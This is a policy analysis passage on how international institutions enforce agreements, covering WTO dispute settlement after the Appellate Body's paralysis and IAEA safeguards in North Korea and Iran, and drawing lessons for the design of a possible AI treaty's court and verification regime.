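American complaints about the Appellate Body predate the Trump administration, and some have merit. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists several, including missed deadlines, judges who stayed on after their terms, opinions on questions that did not need to be answered to resolve a case, and the treatment of past rulings as precedent.

The cotton appeal overran its 90-day limit by 46 days, which mattered little in a dispute that lasted for years. Defenders of the Appellate Body blame such delays on translation and a growing number of complex cases, and add that empty seats made later delays worse. The Appellate Body wrote its own rule allowing judges to finish cases after their terms expired, though replacing them midway would have meant hearing the case again.

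The US objection to precedent is more serious. In 2008 the Appellate Body held that panels should follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. The US government argues that only WTO members may adopt binding interpretations. But governments and traders need similar cases to end similarly, and the Dispute Settlement Understanding lists predictability as an aim.

The most serious accusation is that the judges invented obligations members had never accepted. American officials say they have identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The best known concerns *zeroing*, a way of calculating anti-dumping duties, which countries impose on imports sold for less than in their home market. Suppose a foreign company sells a machine for $100 at home, and sells one in America for $90 and another for $110. On average it isn't dumping. With zeroing, officials count the dumping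 on the second American sale as zero instead of minus $10, so they find $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, a margin of 5 per cent.

The US government had a reasonable grievance over zeroing. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice, although the anti-dumping agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's reading wherever the text permits more than one. According to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, the judges ignored this requirement because they could not reconcile it with the general rules for interpreting treaties, and later arbitrators arguably handled it better.

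In the published panel discussion *After Doha, After WTO?* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues), Rachel Brewster, a trade lawyer at Duke University, partly excuses the judges. She argues that WTO members could not finish the negotiations that would have clarified their rules, so they asked the judges to settle the ambiguities. Judges under an AI agreement would probably face the same pressure sooner, since developers change their methods much faster than governments amend treaties.

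In 2019, David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted principles that restated the 90-day limit and said that rulings were not binding precedent. The United States rejected them, saying that members first had to understand why the judges had ignored the existing limits. *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty* (Kanth, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the US envoy was also citing American sovereignty. The United States now objects both to how the judges behaved and to outside judgment itself. Reform might meet the first objection, but it will not meet the second.

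### How an appeal stops a sanction

An appeal "into the void" works as follows:

1. The panel sends its report to all members, and the Dispute Settlement Body must adopt it within 60 days unless there is a consensus against it or a party appeals.
2. The loser appeals. Under Article 16.4 of the Understanding, the Dispute Settlement Body then cannot consider the report until the appeal is over.
3. With no judges to hear it, the appeal never ends, and members never adopt the report.
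4. Without an adopted report, the loser has no legal duty to change its measure and no deadline for doing so.
5. The winner cannot obtain authority to retaliate, because that depends on a missed deadline.

A losing party can again veto a ruling, as it could under the GATT, by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* describes this as a legal way to escape an adverse report and its consequences. In the deterrence condition, the probability of an authorised sanction falls to zero. If the Appellate Body had been empty in October 2004, the United States could have ended the cotton case with the same appeal it filed.

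In February 2026 the United States appealed a panel ruling to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals because the United States blocks the appointment of its judges. The panel had upheld Chinese claims against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States made the appeal and blocked appointments for the 95th time at the same meeting. Governments that want the Appellate Body restored also use this tactic. In November 2025 the European Union and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on steel duties.

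In *WTO Dispute Settlement*, Ala'i (2026) counts 31 rulings that members had appealed to the blocked Appellate Body by January 2026. Other counts differ slightly, and hers predates the American appeal of February. The threat of an appeal also affects rulings that nobody has appealed. In April 2023 a panel found for Taiwan in a dispute over Indian tariffs on technology products. Third World Network reports that the two sides have since postponed adoption of the ruling at least nine times. Taiwan presumably agrees to wait because India could otherwise block the ruling by appealing.

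WTO panels still work, but a government that loses at one now negotiates knowing that it can block the ruling by appealing to the paralysed Appellate Body. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system is not functioning. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members have brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis and still settle disputes in committees and private talks.

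The European Union in 2021 and Brazil in 2022 gave themselves powers to retaliate without WTO authorisation when an opponent loses at a panel and appeals to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. Using these powers would break the WTO's ban on unauthorised retaliation. *The World Trade Organization After Trump* (Howse, 2026) finds that governments have already broken this ban in response to Trump's tariffs, though so far on a modest scale.

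### The substitute appeals court

In April 2020, nineteen participants, including the European Union, China and Brazil, set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) for disputes with one another. It is based on a little-used article of the Understanding that lets disputing parties choose arbitration.

The WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020) requires the two sides in a dispute to agree to arbitrate any appeal. They must do so within 60 days of the panel's creation, before either knows who will win. A side that wants to appeal the panel's conclusions must ask the panel to suspend its work before the report goes to all members. This prevents either side from blocking the report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten then have 90 days to decide,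 unless the parties agree to more. Their award binds the parties without needing adoption by the Dispute Settlement Body, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

Cambodia joined the arrangement in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members that account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* in The Brussels Times. The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea have not joined.

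MPIA arbitrators have decided two appeals. In December 2022 they largely sided with the European Union against Colombian duties on frozen fries. Colombia revoked the duties in March 2026. The European Commission's *Access to Colombia’s frozen fries market restored for EU exporters* (2026) calls this the first full compliance through the MPIA. The second appeal, in 2025, concerned orders by Chinese courts that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. The arbitrators met the 90-day limit and reversed parts of a panel report that had favoured China. Separately, the European Union and Türkiye arranged their own arbitration over pharmaceuticals in 2022.

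Brewster is surprised that states have used the MPIA so little. One explanation is that a losing state has less reason to appeal when it cannot block the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. Costa Rica, for instance, accepted a ruling in Mexico's favour in a dispute over avocados. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc found that participants have imposed fewer trade barriers on one another, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*. This is encouraging, though the governments that joined may already have been on better terms.

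The MPIA binds only its participants, so it cannot help a country in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined. A participant can also leave by giving notice, although it remains bound in cases where it has already agreed to arbitrate. Participants choose the ten arbitrators by consensus, the same rule that let the United States block appointments to the Appellate Body. But unlike Appellate Body members, MPIA arbitrators have no fixed terms. Participants planned to start renewing the pool after two years but took almost five, and the original arbitrators kept hearing cases in the meantime.

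### Reform after the 2026 ministerial conference

In June 2022, WTO ministers promised a fully working dispute system by 2024. They missed the deadline, and members have reported no movement on any part of the system since December 2024, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). Positions had come closer only on how to help developing countries bring cases.

Ministers met again in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that they ended the conference without an overall declaration or agreement on its core priorities. The chair's summary put off dispute reform until "conditions are ripe". Since then the Dispute Settlement Body has held information sessions, including one on making panel reports final, which would abolish appeals. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the General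 Council took no decisions on reform in October. The United States will not accept a working Appellate Body while the talks continue, so it has little reason to hurry them.

### Who decides what national security requires

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, to arms and other military supplies, or to a "war or other emergency in international relations". A member may also withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests.

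The dispute is about how much of the article the words "which it considers" govern. The United States reads them as governing all of it, so a panel must stop as soon as a government invokes security. The argument for this reading is that foreign trade lawyers are not competent to judge a threat to a nation or accountable for a mistake, and that a government will ignore them if they try. The danger is that governments can call almost anything a security measure. In 1975, for example, Sweden restricted shoe imports, saying its defence planning required a domestic shoe industry.

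A panel first ruled on the question in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, in April 2019. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Central Asia. It claimed, with American support on this point, that the panel had no power to review its reasons. The panel disagreed and set out a test:

- Whether a war or emergency exists is a question of fact for the panel. An emergency can be an armed conflict, open or latent, a heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
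- The member defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely it must explain them.
- The member decides whether its measure is necessary, provided that the measure has some plausible connection with those interests.

Russia passed this test because of its conflict with Ukraine since 2014, and neither side appealed. The test is lenient, but governments can fail it. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no plausible connection between that emergency and the Saudi failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts.

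In December 2022, WTO panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye about American tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The US government argued that excess production around the world was weakening industries that its defence relied on. The panels held that an emergency under the national security exception requires critical or serious international tension, and that excess metal production did not qualify. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed them the following month to the blocked Appellate Body, which could not hear the appeals.

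Harlan Cohen, another participant in the discussion that Liu and colleagues published, argues that the line between economics and security was always artificial. He says that it held for some decades because powerful states felt secure under the trade rules, and that they no longer do.

### China's complaint about chip exports

In October 2022, the US government began requiring licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. China requested consultations on 12 December (case DS615). Its main claim was under Article XI of the GATT, which forbids most restrictions on exports other than duties. It also alleged discrimination, unreasonable administration of the rules, and breaches of the agreements on services, investment and patents, according to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*.

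The United States replied that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement, and repeated this in a letter to Taiwan, which had asked to join the talks. It refused a similar request from Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine (Taipei Times, 2023).

A panel would probably have found that the licences restricted exports, and the case would then have depended on Article XXI. The US government could have argued that the chips indirectly supplied the Chinese military, but its rules also covered civilian buyers. It could also have claimed an emergency, and the panel would have had to decide whether rivalry between two countries with full diplomatic relations and extensive trade was serious enough to count as one. If the panel had accepted either argument, the US government could easily have passed the rest of the *Traffic in Transit* test, because a connection between advanced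 chips and military power is plausible.

No panel considered any of this. The USTR's chronology still lists the case as pending and records nothing after February 2023. China could have insisted on a panel once 60 days had passed. It may have held back because it restricts exports too. Since 2023 it has required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and it defends this requirement on security grounds. A ruling that narrowed the exception could therefore have hurt both governments. The prospect of an appeal into the void may also have discouraged China, but this seems a weaker explanation, because the same prospect did not stop it from pursuing its case on the Inflation Reduction Act to a ruling.

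### What an AI court would need

An AI court could guard against empty seats by keeping its judges in office until their successors arrive, as the International Court of Justice does. UN members elect that court's judges by majority vote, with no veto. A first ruling could also take effect automatically if nobody decided the appeal within, say, 60 days. Some mistakes would then stand, though in the cotton case the appeals changed little. The court would need secure funding as well. In late 2019 the United States accepted the WTO's next budget only after members had sharply cut spending on the Appellate Body.

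These rules would stop a member from disabling the court while still benefiting from the rest of the agreement, but not from leaving or ignoring a ruling. They might also make some governments less willing to join, since a veto over judges gives them some protection against rulings they cannot accept.

The security exception is harder to fix, because security would be the main subject of an AI agreement. A government that exceeded a limit on training runs would say that it needed the model for its defence, and if the agreement let each government judge that for itself, the limit would not bind anyone. Copying Article XXI's clause on withholding information would be just as damaging, because a state could then refuse to show inspectors the records of any data centre it called sensitive.

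An AI treaty could instead let a state invoke security without review, provided the other parties may immediately suspend equivalent obligations towards it. That might work for a duty to share test results. For a cap on training, the equivalent obligation is the cap itself, so one state's claim could release every party from it. A cap would therefore need judges who can reject a security claim and some way for them to hear secret evidence. The United States has refused to accept this kind of review at the WTO.

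## North Korea, 1992 to 2006: how IAEA inspection exposed a false declaration

In 1993 North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors into two sites, saying they were military. Under the agency's rules, that claim did not settle the matter. Its Board of Governors found North Korea in violation 51 days after the formal request for access, without proof that the country had diverted plutonium to a weapon. North Korea could not appeal. The UN first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme thirteen years later, after the country had tested a bomb.

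### How inspectors check a state's declaration

States without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements that follow a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The stated aims of safeguards are the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

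A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and it makes up at least 20 per cent of highly enriched uranium. *Detection time* is the time inspectors have to notice that material has been diverted. The agency bases it on how fast a well-prepared state could turn each material into metal parts for a weapon.

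| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

These goals are planning guidelines, and Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, judged them inadequate in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). He pointed out that a state could finish its weapon parts well before the one-month goal expired. Even a month would be too short for the agency to report and for diplomats to act. He also thought the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times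 too large, since a skilled designer could make a small bomb with 1 kg of plutonium.

Safeguards start when the state declares its nuclear material in an initial report and describes the design of each plant. Inspectors use the design to choose where to measure. Each plant's operator then keeps a ledger of its material. At intervals the operator counts and weighs everything on site and sends the IAEA an itemised list of each material's type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors compare the list with the ledger and with their own measurements.

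Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container, and a camera records who moved what. These measures make it harder for a state to borrow plutonium from another plant for the day of an inspection, or to replace fuel with dummies. Inspectors also take small samples for laboratory analysis, which can show what a material is made of and often how the state produced it.

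Under the agreement, the agency checks the state's initial report through *ad hoc inspections*, then visits agreed points in declared plants through *routine inspections*. If it considers the state's information inadequate, it may ask for a *special inspection* of other points in those plants or of places outside them.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which looks for AI equivalents of the IAEA's tools, attributes the verification system's effectiveness to cross-checking. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors measure, and checks both against outside information such as trade records and news reports. A cheating state must therefore keep several independent records consistent.

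### Why missing plutonium may not be missing

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors calculate how much material the books cannot explain:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero at a reactor, where fuel comes in numbered assemblies. It is almost never zero at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the inside of pipes.

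Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 540 kg. On paper 60 kg is missing, enough for seven bombs by the agency's measure. But the agency expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in a plutonium reprocessing plant's accounts. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so honest errors could easily explain the missing 60 kg.

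Because the 80 kg is a standard deviation, it can be used to estimate how often inspectors would detect a theft. If inspectors accept no more than a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest plant, and errors follow a normal distribution, they can raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kg appears to be missing. A state that took 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a state that took nothing. The chance of detection would reach 95 per cent only if the state took about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

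Balancing the accounts every month makes a sudden loss easier to detect. With the same 1 per cent error, the monthly uncertainty is under 7 kg, and inspectors would notice a sudden loss of 8 kg about a third of the time. But the operator has to take inventory twelve times a year, and twelve tests give a plant that has diverted nothing a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Cochran estimated that a state with a reprocessing plant of this size could divert a significant quantity in about a month without the agency detecting it.

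Under the standard agreement, inspectors must state how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. A shortfall does not necessarily mean that somebody took the material, so to show a diversion, inspectors usually need evidence that does not depend on weighing all of it.

### What inspectors had missed in Iraq

Good accounts of declared material also don't help if a state uses other material elsewhere. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a weapon, some of them in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors did not visit those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

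After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear sites to the IAEA. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The inspectors then uncovered a large secret enrichment programme. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July.

Inspectors had mostly checked whether Iraq's declaration was *correct*, meaning that the listed material was present in the listed amounts, and had hardly checked whether it was *complete*. The agreements already covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, so the agency had a legal basis for looking further. But it lacked the information to do so and was not in the habit of trying. In February 1992, three months before North Korea submitted its declaration, the Board reaffirmed that the agency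 could use special inspections to look for undeclared material.

### What the samples showed in North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985 and owed the IAEA a safeguards agreement within 18 months. The agreement took effect in April 1992, nearly five years late, and the government submitted its initial report on 4 May. Fischer (1997) writes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, part of the agency's official history, that the report contained some surprises. It listed a small working reactor at Nyongbyon (also spelled Yongbyon), two much larger reactors under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

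The government showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said this was all it had separated at the plant, and that it had done so in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods. The plutonium was only a little over 1 per cent of a significant quantity, and it mattered mainly as evidence of the plant's history.

When uranium fuel sits in a reactor, some of it turns into plutonium, and the mix of plutonium isotopes changes as the fuel stays in longer. Reprocessing removes nearly all the plutonium and leaves traces in liquid waste. If the separated plutonium and the waste come from the same batch of fuel, their plutonium isotopes should match.

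In July 1992 the agency began to notice that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the waste. Traces in the waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium should have left waste that inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested several reprocessing operations rather than one. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, described the plutonium and the waste as "like two gloves which don't match" in a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993).

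Weighing errors can hide a few kilograms of plutonium from material accounting, but they cannot change the isotopes in a sample. However, inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. A few grams would have meant little more than an undeclared experiment, while several kilograms might have been enough for a bomb.

More waste could have helped settle the question, and waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that separating one kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, separating a significant quantity would produce about 1,600 cubic metres.

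The United States gave the agency satellite images of two likely waste stores at Nyongbyon. One was a building that two agency officials had visited in September 1992, when they saw a single storey containing military equipment. Images taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now concealed. At the other site, workers had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees. Its layout resembled that of the waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which the agency already knew.

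### The refused inspection

Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would accept more readily than a special inspection. Talks in Vienna and Pyongyang failed. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection of both sites. It was the first time the agency had sought one at an undeclared location. North Korea objected that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and that the agency was relying on information from a third party.

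The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore relevant images. Blix also said that military equipment did not exempt a site from inspection, but he offered to discuss how to protect legitimate secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples.

The objection to outside intelligence was reasonable, because a government that supplies images to an inspectorate chooses which ones to supply and may have its own reasons for wanting a particular state accused. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that documents the United States had passed on about alleged Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Intelligence is safer as a reason to inspect a site than as proof of what is there, and the agency used the images of North Korea that way, to show where it needed to take samples.

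The Board met in closed session in late February and saw the images. On the 25th it declared access "essential and urgent" without a vote, and asked Blix to report again within a month. North Korea first answered that a joint American and South Korean military exercise had put it in a "state of semi-war". On 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal takes effect three months after notice, so the safeguards agreement still applied. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

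### Reporting a state without proving diversion

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out the Board's two findings and their legal basis. One was that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement by refusing to cooperate and by denying inspectors information and access. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

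The other finding was that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. This finding rested on Article 19 of North Korea's agreement, which copies paragraph 19 of the standard text. Under that paragraph, the Board can report a state when the agency cannot verify this, even if the Board has not found that the state took any plutonium.

Article 19 is looser than Article XII.C in one way, because the Board "may" report the state but does not have to. It also requires the Board to consider how much assurance safeguards have already provided, and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. North Korea had plenty of opportunity, since by the time of the finding it had received six inspection teams, and senior officials had met three times in two capitals.

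Other articles prevented delay. A state can normally take a dispute over its agreement to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding, but Article 22 excludes disputes about an Article 19 finding. Article 18 also lets the Board demand urgent action without waiting for arbitration to finish. North Korea therefore could not block a finding by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, as a losing WTO member can. A single government could not have protected it on the Board either, because no member has a veto.

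The argument for this standard is that the state controls the evidence. If inspectors had to prove diversion, a government could protect itself by denying them access, and it would be safer the more it hid. An innocent state can usually clear itself by letting inspectors in, so wrongful findings should be rare. WTO panels apply a weaker version of this approach when they draw adverse inferences from a government's refusal to provide evidence. The Board only had to decide whether the agency could do its work without seeing inside the building, so it did not need to infer what was there.

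The standard also has drawbacks. A state may refuse access to protect a legitimate secret that has nothing to do with plutonium. "Not able to verify" is also open to interpretation, because no inspector can be certain that a whole country contains no undeclared material, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is too much. The Board both endorsed the request for access and judged the refusal, and its later decisions on Iran were more openly political. In a memorandum for the treaty's 1995 review conference, North Korea called the inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication" by the agency's staff (DPRK, 1995). An arbitrator from outside the agency might have made that accusation harder to sustain, though it would have added some delay.

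The evidence was strong enough to support the finding. The doubts arose from North Korea's own plutonium and waste, months before the agency asked for the special inspection, and a few more samples could have tested North Korea's explanation. The finding did not establish how much plutonium the country had.

### Thirteen years from finding to sanctions

In January 1992 the members of the Security Council promised "appropriate measures" against any violation the IAEA reported. On 11 May 1993 the Council adopted Resolution 825 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement, but set no deadline or penalty.

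A month later, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend it. North Korea let inspectors back into the declared sites but restricted their work. That September, its atomic energy minister wrote to Blix to complain that the agency was insisting on inspection alone. He called the nuclear question a political issue. The IAEA (1993) forwarded the letter to the Security Council.

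In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its working reactor. The IAEA had wanted to record each rod's position so that it could work out how long the fuel had been there, and therefore how much plutonium North Korea might have separated earlier. Fischer writes that North Korea removed the rods in such haste and disorder that this became virtually impossible. The unloading destroyed the best remaining evidence while governments were still discussing how to respond to the original violation.

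On 10 June the Board suspended technical assistance, one of the few penalties it can impose itself. Three days later North Korea left the agency. On 16 June the United States proposed UN sanctions that would gradually increase, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former US President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang that week and helped restart negotiations.

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The reactors would cost about $4 billion, and South Korea was expected to pay more than half. North Korea would not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the new reactors had been built. Fischer expected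 this to keep inspectors out of the two waste sites for at least five to seven years.

As in the cotton dispute, the parties settled only once a penalty was close, though it is hard to separate the effect of the sanctions threat from the effects of the risk of war and Carter's diplomacy. The violator paid in the cotton case, but here other countries promised to pay North Korea. American critics objected that this rewarded it for stopping something it should never have started. Supporters replied that the agreement stopped plutonium production and that nobody had a credible alternative. Plutonium production did stop for eight years, and one of the unfinished reactors alone could have made 40 to 50 kg a year.

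The arrangement collapsed in late 2002. The United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, and together with its partners stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already used all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. The treaty's other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was lawful.

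The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council took no action. North Korea said it had reprocessed the roughly 8,000 fuel rods it had unloaded in 1994, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in major weapons and in goods for its nuclear and missile programmes, banned sales of luxury goods to it, and froze the assets of people and companies involved in the programmes.

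The sanctions came thirteen and a half years after the Board's finding, in response to the nuclear test rather than the refused inspection. In terms of the deterrence condition, inspectors detected the violation and the Board confirmed it quickly, but the chance of a sanction was low because China could veto one, and the United States and South Korea had to consider what a war would do to Seoul. Better inspection would not have changed either fact, and it might have brought the crisis forward.

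The other weakness was that states could leave the treaty. The safeguards agreement ends when a state leaves, so a state can build plants under the agency's supervision, withdraw with three months' notice and keep them. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, but did not specify the consequences. Inspectors returned to Nyongbyon in 2007 under a new deal, but according to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency reported in 2022 that it had had no access to any site in the country since April 2009.

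### The Additional Protocol

The agency had begun to overhaul its methods in 1993 with a project called Programme 93+2. Existing agreements allowed some of the changes, such as wider use of environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant and analyse the dust for tiny particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. Other changes needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text for granting it.

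A state that accepts the protocol declares, as well as its nuclear material, its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture and export of centrifuges and other key equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. A secret programme needs at least some of these, so the state must either declare them or risk that a supplier's records will contradict its declaration.

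The protocol also gives inspectors *complementary access*. They can visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take environmental samples at other locations, although a state that cannot provide access may offer another way to answer the agency's questions. States can protect commercial or military secrets by limiting what inspectors see, as long as the agency can still resolve its doubts.

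Complementary access is less confrontational than a special inspection because inspectors can visit a building without first accusing anybody. Requesting a special inspection amounts to a public statement that the agency doubts what the state has told it. Fischer thought the North Korean dispute had shown how confrontational the procedure was, and the agency has been reluctant to use it since. For example, it did not request a special inspection in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected secret reactor there in 2007 and the government restricted further visits. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors could probably have asked to see the lower storey at Nyongbyon as part of a nuclear site, with a day's notice.

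States choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of these states, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. North Korea has never had an Additional Protocol in force, and Iran has twice begun to apply one and then stopped.

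## Iran, 2002 to 2026: a political board rules and the Security Council sanctions

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran fifteen months after the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance, compared with more than thirteen years for North Korea. But the Board took much longer to rule on Iran. It found against North Korea within two months of asking to inspect the suspected sites, whereas it waited almost two years to rule on Iranian breaches that IAEA inspectors had already described in detail.

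### From a secret plant to sanctions

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Building Natanz in secret was arguably legal, because Iran's arrangement with the agency at the time required it to hand over the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors who followed up the announcement found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material and experiments.

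In June 2003 the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had not declared uranium it had imported in 1991. His fuller report in November described a centrifuge programme that Iran had kept secret for 18 years, laser enrichment, and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. He wrote that Iran had a policy of concealment, but that he had so far seen no evidence of a weapons programme.

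The Board "strongly deplored" the breaches that month without calling them non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol, and they feared that a referral to the Security Council would end the arrangement. The talks continued until August 2005, when Iran rejected a European offer and resumed making the gas that centrifuges enrich. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one. Venezuela voted against, and twelve states, including Russia and China, abstained. The talks had ended, but the evidence was mostly the same breaches that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003.

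The Board postponed its report to the Security Council and gave Iran more time. Iran restarted enrichment research in January 2006, and on 4 February the Board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to refer Iran to the Council. Russia and China supported the referral after the permanent members agreed that the Council would not act until March. On 31 July the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment within a month, but Iran refused. On 23 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which banned the supply of goods for enrichment, reprocessing and missiles and froze the assets of 22 people and organisations.

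| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition group names Natanz and Arak | 14 August 2002 | |
| First report of undeclared material | 6 June 2003 | 296 |
| Detailed report of the breaches | 10 November 2003 | 157 |
| Non-compliance finding | 24 September 2005 | 684 |
| Referral to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 133 |
| First sanctions | 23 December 2006 | 322 |

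The whole process took 1,592 days, or about four years and four months, and 43 per cent of that time was spent waiting for a finding.

The Council created a new obligation for Iran to suspend enrichment, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply. Strictly speaking, the sanctions punished that refusal rather than the breaches the Board had found. They did not stop the programme. Iran was running a few hundred centrifuges when the sanctions began and had installed about 19,000 by the time it agreed to a deal in 2015. American and European restrictions on its oil and banks, which went well beyond what the Council required, probably did more than the Council's sanctions to bring Iran to that deal.

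### Similar breaches, different findings

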